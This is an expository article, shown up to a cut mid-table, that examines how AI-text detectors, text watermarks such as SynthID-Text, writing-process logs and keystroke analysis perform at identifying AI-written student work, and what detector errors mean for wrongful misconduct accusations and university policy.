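Shan and colleagues' results support the idea of a shared machine style. They compared about 45,000 texts by people and eight language models in five genres, including encyclopedia articles, abstracts and short stories. A standard statistical model using 14 simple measurements of each text, such as sentence length and the share of punctuation, classified 91.7% of the texts correctly. The Danish ghostwriter detector classified 87.5% correctly and needed each pupil's earlier essays to do so.

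Two measurements contributed most to distinguishing AI texts from human ones across nearly all the models and genres. AI texts repeated words less and used their vocabulary more evenly, which Shan and colleagues call higher entropy. This is consistent with the low perplexity of AI text, because a text can draw on a wide vocabulary while each word is still easy to predict from the words before it.

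Accuracy was above 95% for six of the eight models but 79.5% for the largest, GPT-OSS 120B. In a smaller test, it was 82.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. These figures don't predict the accuracy of commercial detectors, which use far more information than 14 measurements, but they suggest that the common style is stronger in some models than in others.

AI editing had different effects in a test where three models edited 1,000 human texts under 31 instructions, producing 273,420 versions. Editing mainly reduced the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, relative to words like "the" and "of". It hardly changed how often words were repeated, and it slightly lowered entropy instead of raising it.

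Shan and colleagues then measured how often a randomly chosen AI text scored as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, where guessing would give 50%. With the 14 simple measurements, the figure was 97% for generated text but only 80% for edited text. A neural detector built to recognise editing reached 97% for edited text, but it was worse than the simple measurements at telling edited text from generated text (85% against 98%). A university that permits editing and prohibits generation needs to distinguish edited text from generated text, and a detector that returns a single "AI" score does not do this.

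### How well commercial detectors do on plain text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, provide the strongest independent case for detectors. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and had each of four language models write a counterpart to every one. With the cut-off at 0.5, halfway along the scale, the detectors made these errors:

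| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| RoBERTa (free, trained on a 2019 model's output) | 95% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The free detector missed little AI-written text only because it flagged almost everything. Anyone who concluded from a similar free tool that detection does not work was right about that tool, but not necessarily about other detectors.

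A detector that produced no false positives in 1,992 passages could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.15%. Even at that rate, if it caught 98% of AI texts and only 3% of texts were AI-written, 95% of its flags would be correct. No human marker in the Deakin trials came close to that accuracy. Pangram cost about two cents a passage on average, compared with $10 for the panel of five expert readers.

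Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution decide what false positive rate it can tolerate and then adjust each detector to stay below it. When they capped false positives at 0.01%, the detector Pangram still missed only about 1% of most models' text. However, the sample was too small to verify a rate that low. One false positive among its 1,992 human-written passages is already 0.05%, so the cap only required Pangram to produce none on this sample. They also chose the cut-offs using the same passages on which they measured the results, which makes every detector look more accurate than it is.

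Detection results have changed little with newer models. Epoch AI tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026 on 495 pre-2022 passages by 99 established writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of them fiction. Each detector missed at most two of the 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a short, plain prompt.

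GPTZero, in its 2026 benchmark, and Pangram both claim false positive rates below 1%, according to Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. The companies have an interest in reporting low rates, but independent tests on unedited human prose have found roughly similar ones.

None of this testing used student essays. Jabarian and Imas drew their human-written passages from public collections, which the detector companies may have used for training. More important, neither they nor Epoch AI tested Turnitin's detector, which appears in most university disputes. A lecturer who reads that detectors are now nearly perfect may therefore be using one that these studies didn't test. Results also go out of date quickly, and the University of Kentucky warns in its guidance that a detector's accuracy can change within a semester as companies release and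 alter their models.

Some researchers expect detection to fail eventually whatever the tool. Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, describe a mathematical ceiling that depends on the total variation distance between human and AI writing. This distance, TV, is the largest gap between the two in the probability of producing a text from any given set. It is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if they are identical. The chance that the best possible detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one is at most:

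Ceiling = ½ + TV − TV² ÷ 2

At a TV of 0.2, this ceiling is 68%, which is too low to decide anything about a student. But TV is at least as large as a detector's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, so Pangram's results imply a TV of about 0.97 for the kinds of text that Jabarian and Imas tested. At that TV, the ceiling still exists but barely limits the detection of plain output from current models.

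### When the author is human and the wording is partly not

Karr and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Jabarian and Imas, although the two studies' measurements agree on human text untouched by AI. Karr and colleagues ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Among the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%.

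These later flags may be mistakes, or the academics may have used AI. Karr and colleagues could not tell which, and they avoid calling the flags false positives. They do treat the differences between disciplines as a sign that the detectors are uneven, since Pangram flagged 26.6% of recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 earlier theology abstracts, and it should have flagged some of them if long, abstract words were enough to cause a flag. More AI editing in theology than in chemistry would explain both results, though nobody has checked whether this happened.

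The more damaging result came when Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve each abstract without seeing the paper behind it. Pangram then flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the newer ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Karr and colleagues call these light edits that many institutions would allow. "Light" is generous, because the prompt asked for a rewrite that improved the prose, not just corrections to the grammar. Still, each abstract's author had done the research and written the first version, and many universities would not object to the edited one.

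Jabarian and Imas suggest that universities set a strict cut-off so that a detector would be unlikely to flag help of this kind, but Karr and colleagues' figures cast doubt on that. Raising the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of edited recent abstracts that Pangram flagged only from 85% to 80%, though a far stricter cut-off might reduce it further. Most scores seem to lie near one end of the scale or the other, so a university has less choice between cautious and aggressive settings than the formulas suggest.

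### Writers working in a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-proficiency test. On average the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they were nearly always right about essays by American pupils. The likely reason is that the non-native speakers' word choices were more predictable. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) explains that a limited vocabulary has this effect, and that perplexity tests treat predictable wording as a sign of machine writing.

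The 61% figure describes detectors from 2023, but people still cite it as though it described current tools. Ansari (November 2026) relies on it and on another 2023 test, in which none of 14 detectors reached 80% accuracy. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) also begins with the 61% figure. Do, who runs an education-technology company, then mentions a later test that produced no false positives on 160 genuine student assignments. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2%.

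No later study has measured this bias as directly as the 2023 one. Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Karr and colleagues did not compare native with non-native writers. Classifiers trained on a wide range of human writing should be less prone to this bias than perplexity tests, and the low error rates found elsewhere make a 61% rate hard to believe today. A rate of 3% or 4% for non-native students is much more plausible, and would still be several times the advertised rate.

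Non-native writers are also more likely to have a good reason for using AI to edit. Jabarian, a native French speaker, says in Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research* that AI tools help with grammar and spelling mistakes, and that nobody should be punished for this. A detector might correctly flag AI wording in such a text, but the student would still face an accusation, and better training data would not prevent it.

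### How adaptation affects flags and clearances

Students who expect their work to be checked by a detector can have another program rewrite the chatbot's text, and sellers already offer this service. The share of disguised text that detectors miss varies enormously between studies. Pangram missed almost none in Jabarian and Imas's tests, three detectors missed 10% to 18% in Epoch AI's, and both detectors missed more than 96% in Karr and colleagues'.

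Suppose that half of all texts are AI-written and that a detector has a specificity of 99%. At first it catches 90% of the AI texts. Of 1,000 texts, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 5, so about 99% of the texts it flags are AI-written. It clears the other 545, of which 50 are AI-written, so about 91% of the texts it clears are human-written.

Now suppose rewriting reduces the detector's sensitivity to 50%. It flags 250 AI texts and the same 5 human ones, so 98% of its flags are still right. But it clears 745 texts, 250 of them AI-written, so only 66% of its clearances are right. A company that used these clearances as certificates of human origin would issue more certificates than before, and a third of them would be false.

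| Share of texts that are AI-written | Sensitivity | Flags that are right | Clearances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% | 66% |
| 3% | 90% | 74% | 99.7% |
| 3% | 50% | 61% | 98.5% |

The difference comes from the two likelihood ratios. A flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 90 before adaptation and by 50 after it, which is strong evidence in both cases. A clearance divides those odds by about ten before adaptation but only by two after it, so adaptation weakens certificates far more than accusations. When AI text is rare, as in the last two rows, flags are somewhat less reliable, and clearances look safe mostly because 97% of the texts were human-written to begin with.

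A university may not notice this, because in the example flags fall from 455 to 255 per 1,000 texts, which looks just like a large improvement in honesty.

The example counts every flag on AI-written text as correct, which overstates how often accusations are right when rules permit AI editing. A base rate of half is plausible only for AI use of all kinds. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* cautions that a high score may reflect use that the student disclosed. Students report cheating much less often. In a spring 2024 survey of more than 95,000 American undergraduates, reported by the Miami Herald, about two-thirds had used AI for classwork, and 9% of those users said they had cheated with it.

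Suppose that of 1,000 essays, 500 involve no AI, 300 have AI editing that the rules allow, and 200 are AI-generated in breach of the rules. A detector that flags 1% of the first group, 60% of the second and 90% of the third produces 365 flags, of which 180, or 49%, are for misconduct. If the students who cheated then disguise their essays and the detector catches only half of them, that share drops to 35%, because the students who followed the rules have no reason to disguise their work and are flagged as often as before.

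### Wrongful accusations

The best-documented example of what can follow comes from Australian Catholic University. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that the university registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents. The deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said that investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But documents the journalists obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

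The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Broadley also said that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90% of referrals concerned AI, the other half of confirmed breaches must have come from the remaining 10%, so confirmed breaches made up at most about 20% of referrals. Yet the university says it dismissed only 25%. Either the 90% figure is wrong or more than half of the referrals ended in some other way, perhaps as a finding of poor practice. Either way, the 25% dismissal rate does not measure the detector's false positive rate, because investigators may have dismissed cases against guilty students for lack of proof and upheld some against innocent ones.

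A case could harm a student even if it was later dismissed. One nursing student whom Bergin interviewed waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript said "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she did not get one. Staff asked other students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended. Australian Catholic University's *Turnitin AI Indicator tool* (2025), a notice to staff, announced that the university would turn the detector off from 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot.

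Some American universities have argued against AI detectors by estimating how many papers they would wrongly flag. Washington State University's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection Software* (2026) calculates that a 1% false positive rate would have meant about 1,485 wrong flags among the 148,547 assessments checked in autumn 2024. Vanderbilt University estimated 750 wrong flags among 75,000 papers when it abandoned the detector in 2023. Both estimates assume that students wrote every paper themselves, and both leave out correct flags. If 10% of Washington State's assessments had been AI-written and the detector had caught 90% of those, there would have been about 13,400 correct flags and 1,340 wrong ones, so 91% of flags would have been right. A university could still reasonably decide that 1,340 wrong flags a term would be unfair to students, but that number alone would not show that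 the detector does not work.

According to the same memo, a third of the AI cases before Washington State University's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detector result without supporting evidence.

### Detector evidence in court

Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, submitted a history essay at Adelphi University in New York in November 2024. Turnitin's detector gave it an AI score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write it and submitted results from two other detectors, which both scored it at 0%. The university upheld the accusation, ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop and refused an appeal.

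Marber (2026), a New York trial judge, annulled the finding in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* and ordered the university to remove it from Newby's record. Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector was accurate. The decision rests first on an email from the professor who had made the accusation, encouraging Newby to contest it and to remind the integrity office that the essay "was not written with AI". Marber held that this undermined the case. The judge also found that Adelphi had denied Newby an adviser, ignored the two other detector results, and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal.

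The 0% scores were probably weaker evidence of human authorship than they looked, because a 0% score means little when no one knows how often the detector catches AI text. But the university had treated one detector's result as conclusive, so it could hardly refuse to consider the results of two others.

*Yang v. Neprash*, a 2025 case in Minnesota, involved a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota had expelled after an exam. *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the professor had used no detector and had relied on answers that did not match the student's earlier style and contained ideas from outside the course. The federal court dismissed the student's claim because the university had given detailed notice, allowed an advocate, heard the student's evidence and offered an appeal. Both cases were decided largely on procedure, which is what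 American courts mostly review in university discipline. Neither ruling authorizes or prohibits detector evidence. Steptoe advises universities to treat a detector's flag as a lead to follow up with the student.

### Dropping detectors or keeping them

By 2026 many universities had decided against using AI detectors to find suspect work. According to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), UCLA and UC San Diego dropped AI detection in 2024, the University of Waterloo followed in September 2025 and Curtin University in January 2026. Washington State withdrew its detector in the middle of the following semester. For *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026), Mashabane heard from nine South African universities. Some had stopped using detectors, and one had never used them. Digital Journal's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) reports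 a similar move in the United States.

Some universities have decided to leave Turnitin for reasons besides accuracy. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) cites budget cuts, privacy and equity as well as doubts about the software, and notes that Turnitin cannot detect contract cheating. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton is leaving over fears that the company might train AI on students' work, which Turnitin denies.

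Many universities have kept their detectors. HEPI says that British universities have not followed those that dropped theirs. Moorhouse and Jia write in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (2026) that some institutions now set explicit scores above which they may take disciplinary action. The University of Melbourne uses Turnitin's detector but says that it is not definitive proof. UMSU, its student union, describes a hearing at which the panel asked a student only whether there was any reason the writing might have looked AI-generated. The panel then conceded that the technology was unreliable, and the university dropped the allegation a week later.

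The best argument for keeping a detector is deterrence. Even if a detector flagged only half of AI-written work, and only one in 50 of those flags led to a student repeating the year, cheating would carry the 1 in 100 risk that put off most potential buyers in Rigby and colleagues' experiment. A detector would also slow cheating by students who felt they had to disguise the text. Some courses have little else to rely on. When Washington State cancelled its detector, the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* recorded a concern that not every programme can replace written assignments with in-person assessments.

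*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, however, argues that easy evasion undermines detectors' deterrent effect. Students can also check their risk before submitting. Moorhouse and Jia describe a trade in checking essays for anxious students, much as sellers once offered access to Turnitin's text matching. A cheating student who sees a low score has little to fear, and honest students pay for the same reassurance. There is hardly any direct evidence on how many students detectors deter.

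If detectors deter cheating, deterrence could make certificates more reliable than detection does. When half of all texts are AI-written and a detector catches 50% of them, 66% of the texts it clears are human-written. If fear of the detector reduced the share of AI texts to 20%, that figure would rise to 89%. This works only if the deterred students write their own essays. If they disguise AI-written essays instead, the share of AI texts stays the same and the detector catches fewer of them.

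## Watermarks in AI text

An AI-text detector has to infer from a passage's wording whether a machine wrote it, and the wording typical of AI changes with every new model. A watermark avoids this problem because the model's operator deliberately adds a pattern to the text. Anyone with the matching key can test a passage for that pattern without knowing the model's style or the student's.

### A secret rule for choosing words

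*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple watermarking scheme. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Before each choice, a program combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number that looks random. It uses this number to select part of the vocabulary, called the "green list", and raises the model's score for every token on the list by a fixed amount. The model then chooses a token, and the program selects a different green list for the next one.

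The size of the increase determines how strongly the model favours marked tokens. An increase of 2 multiplies a marked token's odds relative to an unmarked one by e², or about 7.4. If two words were equally likely before the increase and only one is marked, the model will choose that one 88% of the time. After "Barack", however, "Obama" might start with a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is unmarked and every alternative is marked, the model will still write "Obama" 99% of the time. The watermark therefore accumulates where several words would fit and mostly disappears where only one is sensible.

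A person who does not know the rule will use marked tokens only as often as chance predicts. To test a passage of T tokens, the detector recreates the list for each position and counts the marked tokens, G. If γ is the marked share of the vocabulary, then:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(γ × (1 − γ) × T)

The z-score is the number of marked tokens beyond what chance alone would produce on average, divided by the standard deviation of that number. Suppose the program marks a quarter of the vocabulary and a 200-token passage contains 90 marked tokens. Chance alone would produce 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.12, so z is 40 ÷ 6.12, or about 6.5. A 40-token passage with the same proportion has 18 marked tokens, where chance would produce 10 on average. The standard deviation is 2.74, so z is only about 2.9.

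Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a passage if z is above 4. The longer passage easily passes this threshold and the shorter one does not, although the model's bias towards marked tokens was the same in both. Chance alone should push z above 4 in about one in 30,000 human-written passages. At that rate, Washington State University would have expected about five wrong flags in autumn 2024, instead of the 1,485 it estimated for its AI-text detector.

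The threshold caught 98.4% of 500 watermarked passages in a test with 200 tokens per passage and half the vocabulary marked. The misses were mainly predictable text, such as passages the model had memorised. False positives can be more common than the formula implies if a human writer keeps repeating a phrase that happens to contain a marked token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

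### SynthID-Text and the trial in Gemini

The green-list scheme slightly changes the model's probabilities, which could make its writing worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text can avoid this by choosing each token through a tournament. In the simplest form, the program draws two candidates for the next token from the model's usual probabilities. It scores each one 0 or 1 using a secret key and the preceding tokens, then picks the candidate with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The full version repeats this over several rounds with more candidates.

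If the two candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, whereas a human writer's words score 1 half the time. If the model is certain of the next word, both candidates are the same and the tournament adds no sign of a watermark. The scores favour no word in the long run, so "grey" and "overcast" remain as likely as before. A detector with the key averages the scores over the passage and checks whether the average is too high to be due to chance.

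Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking affects quality by giving some users of Gemini, its chatbot, watermarked answers and others unwatermarked ones. The trial covered about 20 million responses, according to Nature Asia's summary of the 2024 *Nature* paper by Dathathri, See and colleagues. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between watermarked and unwatermarked answers, and that people comparing answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

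These ratings are good evidence that a company can watermark its text without annoying its users. They measured only how much people liked the answers, so they don't show how often the detector works on essays.

### Why companies started marking text

Essay mills had no reason to mark their work, since customers were paying for essays they could pass off as their own. Some customers of AI companies want the same thing. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reported that OpenAI's watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but the company was divided over releasing them. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked its text. A company that marks its text alone risks losing such users to a competitor, and a legal duty on all companies reduces that risk.

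Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output, including text, in a machine-readable form, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty does not apply to AI that only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change what the user put in. It took effect on 2 August 2026 for systems placed on the market from that date. A later law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave older systems until 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

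The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary, but the legal duty also applies to companies that don't sign it. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words) but need not mark shorter text. Another firm, PLMJ, notes that the code generally requires more than one kind of mark but accepts a single one for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata. An image or document file can carry a signed credential, but a student who copies the words into a new document leaves the credential behind.

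None of this requires students to disclose anything. The Act requires some users of AI to label generated text, but according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this generally applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even that text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Coursework falls outside this duty, and so would most writing that a company buys as private data.

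California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European rules. Its duties to mark content and offer a detection tool cover images, video and audio but not text. An American company with no European customers could therefore comply with both laws without marking any essays.

### Who marks text in late 2026

Google has been watermarking AI text the longest. In 2024, Google DeepMind extended its SynthID watermark to text from the Gemini app and website. Google now marks most of the text its AI generates, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication.

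Anthropic watermarks text from its Claude models with a version of SynthID-Text. It began with models released from August 2026 and has since added many older ones. The marks apply worldwide because, Anthropic says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit them to one region. According to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, they also apply when people use supported models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services.

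OpenAI has done less. In October 2026 it announced that it would watermark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, it watermarks text only for business customers and developers who connect to its models directly and turn the watermark on. OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. A student outside the EU who asks ChatGPT for an essay will therefore normally receive text without a watermark.

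OpenAI's method, textGrain, combines a green-list scheme with one that, like SynthID-Text, leaves the model's overall probabilities unchanged. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), textGrain also limits how much of the randomness in the model's choices the watermark uses. This makes the output less repetitive but weakens the detector's signal.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own test results. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where there is less choice of words. The European code starts to require a watermark at 200 tokens, a length at which the detector misses about a fifth of passages even on psychology.

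### What a found mark shows, and what a missing one shows

Finding a watermark can be much stronger evidence of machine origin than a detector's score. The false positive rate follows largely from the test's design, so a university can know it without collecting thousands of human-written essays. If the test handles repetition properly, the rate should also be about the same for every writer, because a student with a limited English vocabulary is no more likely than anyone else to pick words from a list randomized with a secret key.

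How strongly a detected watermark indicates AI writing still depends on the detection threshold. At OpenAI's published setting, detecting a watermark multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by about 80, similar to a flag from a good AI-text detector. A test with a false positive rate of 1 in 30,000 could multiply the odds by many thousands. A university would also have to test for each company's watermark separately, because each company has its own key. Three tests, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would together flag about 3% of honest essays.

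A missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text. The text may come from a company that does not watermark its output, or from a model whose weights anyone can download. The law can require distributors to include a watermark with such a model, but the schemes described here act when the model chooses each word, so whoever runs the model can turn them off. Researchers have also trained models to produce a watermark through their weights, but people could still use the models already released without one. Rewriting the text weakens the watermark under any of these schemes.

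The next table assumes that 22% of texts are AI-written, as in the earlier examples, and that one test detects 80% of the texts carrying its watermark, with a false positive rate of 1%.

| Share of AI-written texts that carry the mark | Finds that are right | Clearances that are right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 96% | 95% |
| Half | 92% | 86% |
| A tenth | 72% | 79% |
| None | 22% | 78% |

When only a tenth of AI-written texts carry the watermark, a cleared text is only one percentage point more likely to be human-written than an untested one. A stricter threshold would make positive results reliable again, even in the third row, but it would not make clearances more reliable.

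The share of AI text that carries a watermark is also likely to fall among the people a certificate is meant to stop, because they can learn which services don't add one, much as essay buyers learned which work would pass Turnitin. Watermarks may still catch many students who use the most familiar chatbot without thinking about it. But a company that pays for human writing and accepts every unmarked text will favor suppliers who know where to get unmarked AI text. The absence of a watermark would be stronger evidence of human authorship in a room where the only available AI was one whose watermark the examiner could test for, though an examiner with that much control could remove the AI instead.

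Even a correctly detected watermark does not show what the AI did. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the whole essay carries the watermark. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detectable. Watermark detection should therefore flag lightly edited work less often than ordinary detectors do, although a student who asks for a thorough polish could still end up with a watermarked essay.

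A positive result is harder to interpret in a longer text. Suppose a model writes a fifth of a text, with 45% of its tokens marked, and a student writes the rest, with the 25% that chance predicts. The z-score is only 1.3 for a 200-token passage but 4.1 for a 2,000-token essay, which is enough to flag the essay even though the student wrote four-fifths of it. An honest essay that quotes chatbots at length could also be flagged. An examiner would need to know which passages carry the watermark and whether the rules allowed AI there, which a single yes or no for the whole essay doesn't show.

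### Marks that outsiders cannot check

All these calculations assume that the company marks its text, which is hard to confirm without the key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm it for Claude using only prompts and answers. In the test, the model copied a sentence ending in a string of digits and then chose one of four words, such as fruit names. Ten sentence openings and nine digit strings gave 90 combinations. Since the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, a given string should push the model towards the same word whatever the opening.

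The test worked on a small open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked, but ten versions of the test found nothing on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the same preceding tokens have already occurred. Desyatirikov altered the open model's watermark so that it also counted occurrences in the prompt. The watermark remained active, but the test could no longer detect it because every string it measured was already in the prompt. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's watermark works this way.

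A redesigned test found a clear shift in Fable's choices that was absent from two other Claude models, which Anthropic listed at the time as not watermarked. The result was still inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digit strings more often than others. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of similar size. But after Anthropic watermarked the two other Claude models, one of them developed the same shift as Fable, so a real watermark is the more likely explanation.

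We can learn little from the episode about how well Anthropic's own detector works, because that detector has the key. But a university that wants to rely on a watermark has to trust the company about which models are marked, since when, and how often the detector is wrong. It also needs access to the detector. Anthropic offers access to eligible organisations, including educational ones, and OpenAI offers it to approved researchers and expert organisations. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, the European code requires that the public be able to check for free. Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time.

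There is good reason to be slow about releasing a public watermark detector, because it would let students check disguised work before submitting it. Turnitin accounts once on sale let them do the same, but a public detector would be free. If access stays restricted, though, an accused student may be unable to repeat the test that led to the accusation.

### Opening the supplier's records

Essay suppliers had no reason to mark their work, but some could show what they had supplied, as Chegg did when it opened its records to Monash University. Such records can be stronger evidence than anything in an essay because they link a specific account to a specific assignment and time. They help only if the supplier cooperates, and Chegg had more reason to cooperate than an anonymous essay mill.

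An AI company could do something similar by keeping a searchable log of everything its models write. It might split each answer into overlapping strings of about eight words and store a short numerical code for each string. A university would submit an essay, and the company would count how many of the essay's strings were in the log. Unlike a watermark, this would work on text with little choice of wording, such as mathematics, as long as the passage was distinctive enough not to match by coincidence. The log could also link the text to an account, which today's watermarks deliberately do not do. Anthropic says its mark carries no information about the user, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found a watermark.

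The loss of privacy would be far greater than at Chegg, whose records mostly concerned homework. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and trouble at work. For the search to be complete, a company would have to keep some trace of all these conversations, including any that users had deleted. Storing codes instead of readable text would help if someone stole the log, but not if someone misused the search. An employer could search for the text of an anonymous complaint and learn that a chatbot had helped write it and, if the search also named the account, who had complained.

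If the company answered only "found" or "not found", it would limit this harm, but universities would often have too little information to judge a student fairly. For example, if a student pasted in a finished essay and asked the model to correct the commas, the log would contain nearly the whole essay as the model's output. To clear the student, the company would have to disclose part of a private conversation, the original message proving that the student wrote the essay first. The student could instead share that conversation voluntarily, which would avoid giving universities a right to search everyone's.

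Freshfields reports that the first draft of the European code required such internal logging "where necessary" and that the final version makes it optional. According to PLMJ, the code describes logging as better suited to text than to images or sound, but not sufficient by itself to meet the Act's requirements. Even complete company logs would have no record of an essay that a student generated on a laptop with a downloaded model.

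## Writing records and human-authorship labels

A detector or watermark test that clears a text has only failed to find signs of machine writing. Writers who want to claim that they wrote a text themselves can keep a record of the writing, attach a signed credential to the file, or sign a statement.

### What the writing tools record

The simplest record is the version history that Google Docs and Microsoft 365 keep automatically. In *Detecting plagiarism of AI-generated text in student assessments*, Curtis also suggests programs that track writing, such as Cadmus, Inktrail, Turnitin Clarity and Grammarly Authorship. These save the work at short intervals and record when the student pastes something in, so a lecturer can replay how the essay was written.

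| Tool | Where the student writes | What it records | Who sees the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin Clarity | Its own online editor | Edits, pastes, active and idle time, tab switching, regular snapshots | The instructor, on submission |
| Grammarly Authorship | Word, Google Docs or Grammarly's editor | Typed, pasted and AI-generated text, with some sources, and a replay | The student, who decides whether to share it |
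| Cadmus and Inktrail | Their own platforms | Pastes and regular saves | Teaching staff |

According to Turnitin's guide for students, Clarity saves every five seconds during continuous typing. It logs when a student switches to another tab, but not what the student does there. Grammarly Authorship runs in the browser, so it can often identify where pasted text came from, although Grammarly lists text from a private browsing window as having an unknown source. Mills found in *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta* that Authorship labelled text copied from ChatGPT or Claude as AI, but wrongly marked dictated text as pasted.

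In *Humanly*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared seven such products with their own, using the companies' public documentation. All of them could replay the writing. Most also recorded pasting, but Draftback, which replays the history of a Google Doc, apparently did not. Zhu and colleagues credit only their own tool with detecting when a writer leaves the page, though Turnitin's guide lists this feature for Clarity too.

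A complete log shows that somebody entered the text over time while logged in to an account, but not who composed the sentences. If a student retypes a chatbot's answer, the log will contain no pastes.

### Composing or copying

Researchers studying contract cheating began working on this problem before ChatGPT. For *Detecting Academic Misconduct Using Learning Analytics* (2019), Trezise, Ryan and colleagues had 62 students write freely, copy out a text and copy out their own work. When writing freely, the students typed more slowly, in shorter bursts with longer pauses, and revised more. Software could tell free writing from both kinds of copying.

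This suggested that typing patterns would also expose students who copy out AI text. But the students' typing looked like copying even when the work was their own, so a student who types up a handwritten draft may look just like one who has bought an essay.

Later work partly supports the prediction. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, found that the correlation between content complexity and how much people slowed their typing was 0.35 to 0.55 when they were composing and below 0.15 when they were copying. A simple model using seven typing measurements from 4,971 writers ranked a random piece of composed writing as more natural than a random copied one 83% of the time. That is useful for deciding whom to talk to, but much too weak to establish misconduct.

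Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, got much better results at first. They combined recordings of people copying ChatGPT's answers or putting them into their own words with two older collections in which people had retyped a speech by Steve Jobs or something they had written earlier. On writers the software had not seen before, the best programs made few mistakes. They did worse in a test on one of the older collections, where the topic was also new. The last two columns below assume that 22% of submissions are copied or AI-assisted, the highest base rate used earlier for student cheating:

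| Test | Copied or assisted text missed | Honest text flagged | Flags that are right | Clearances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
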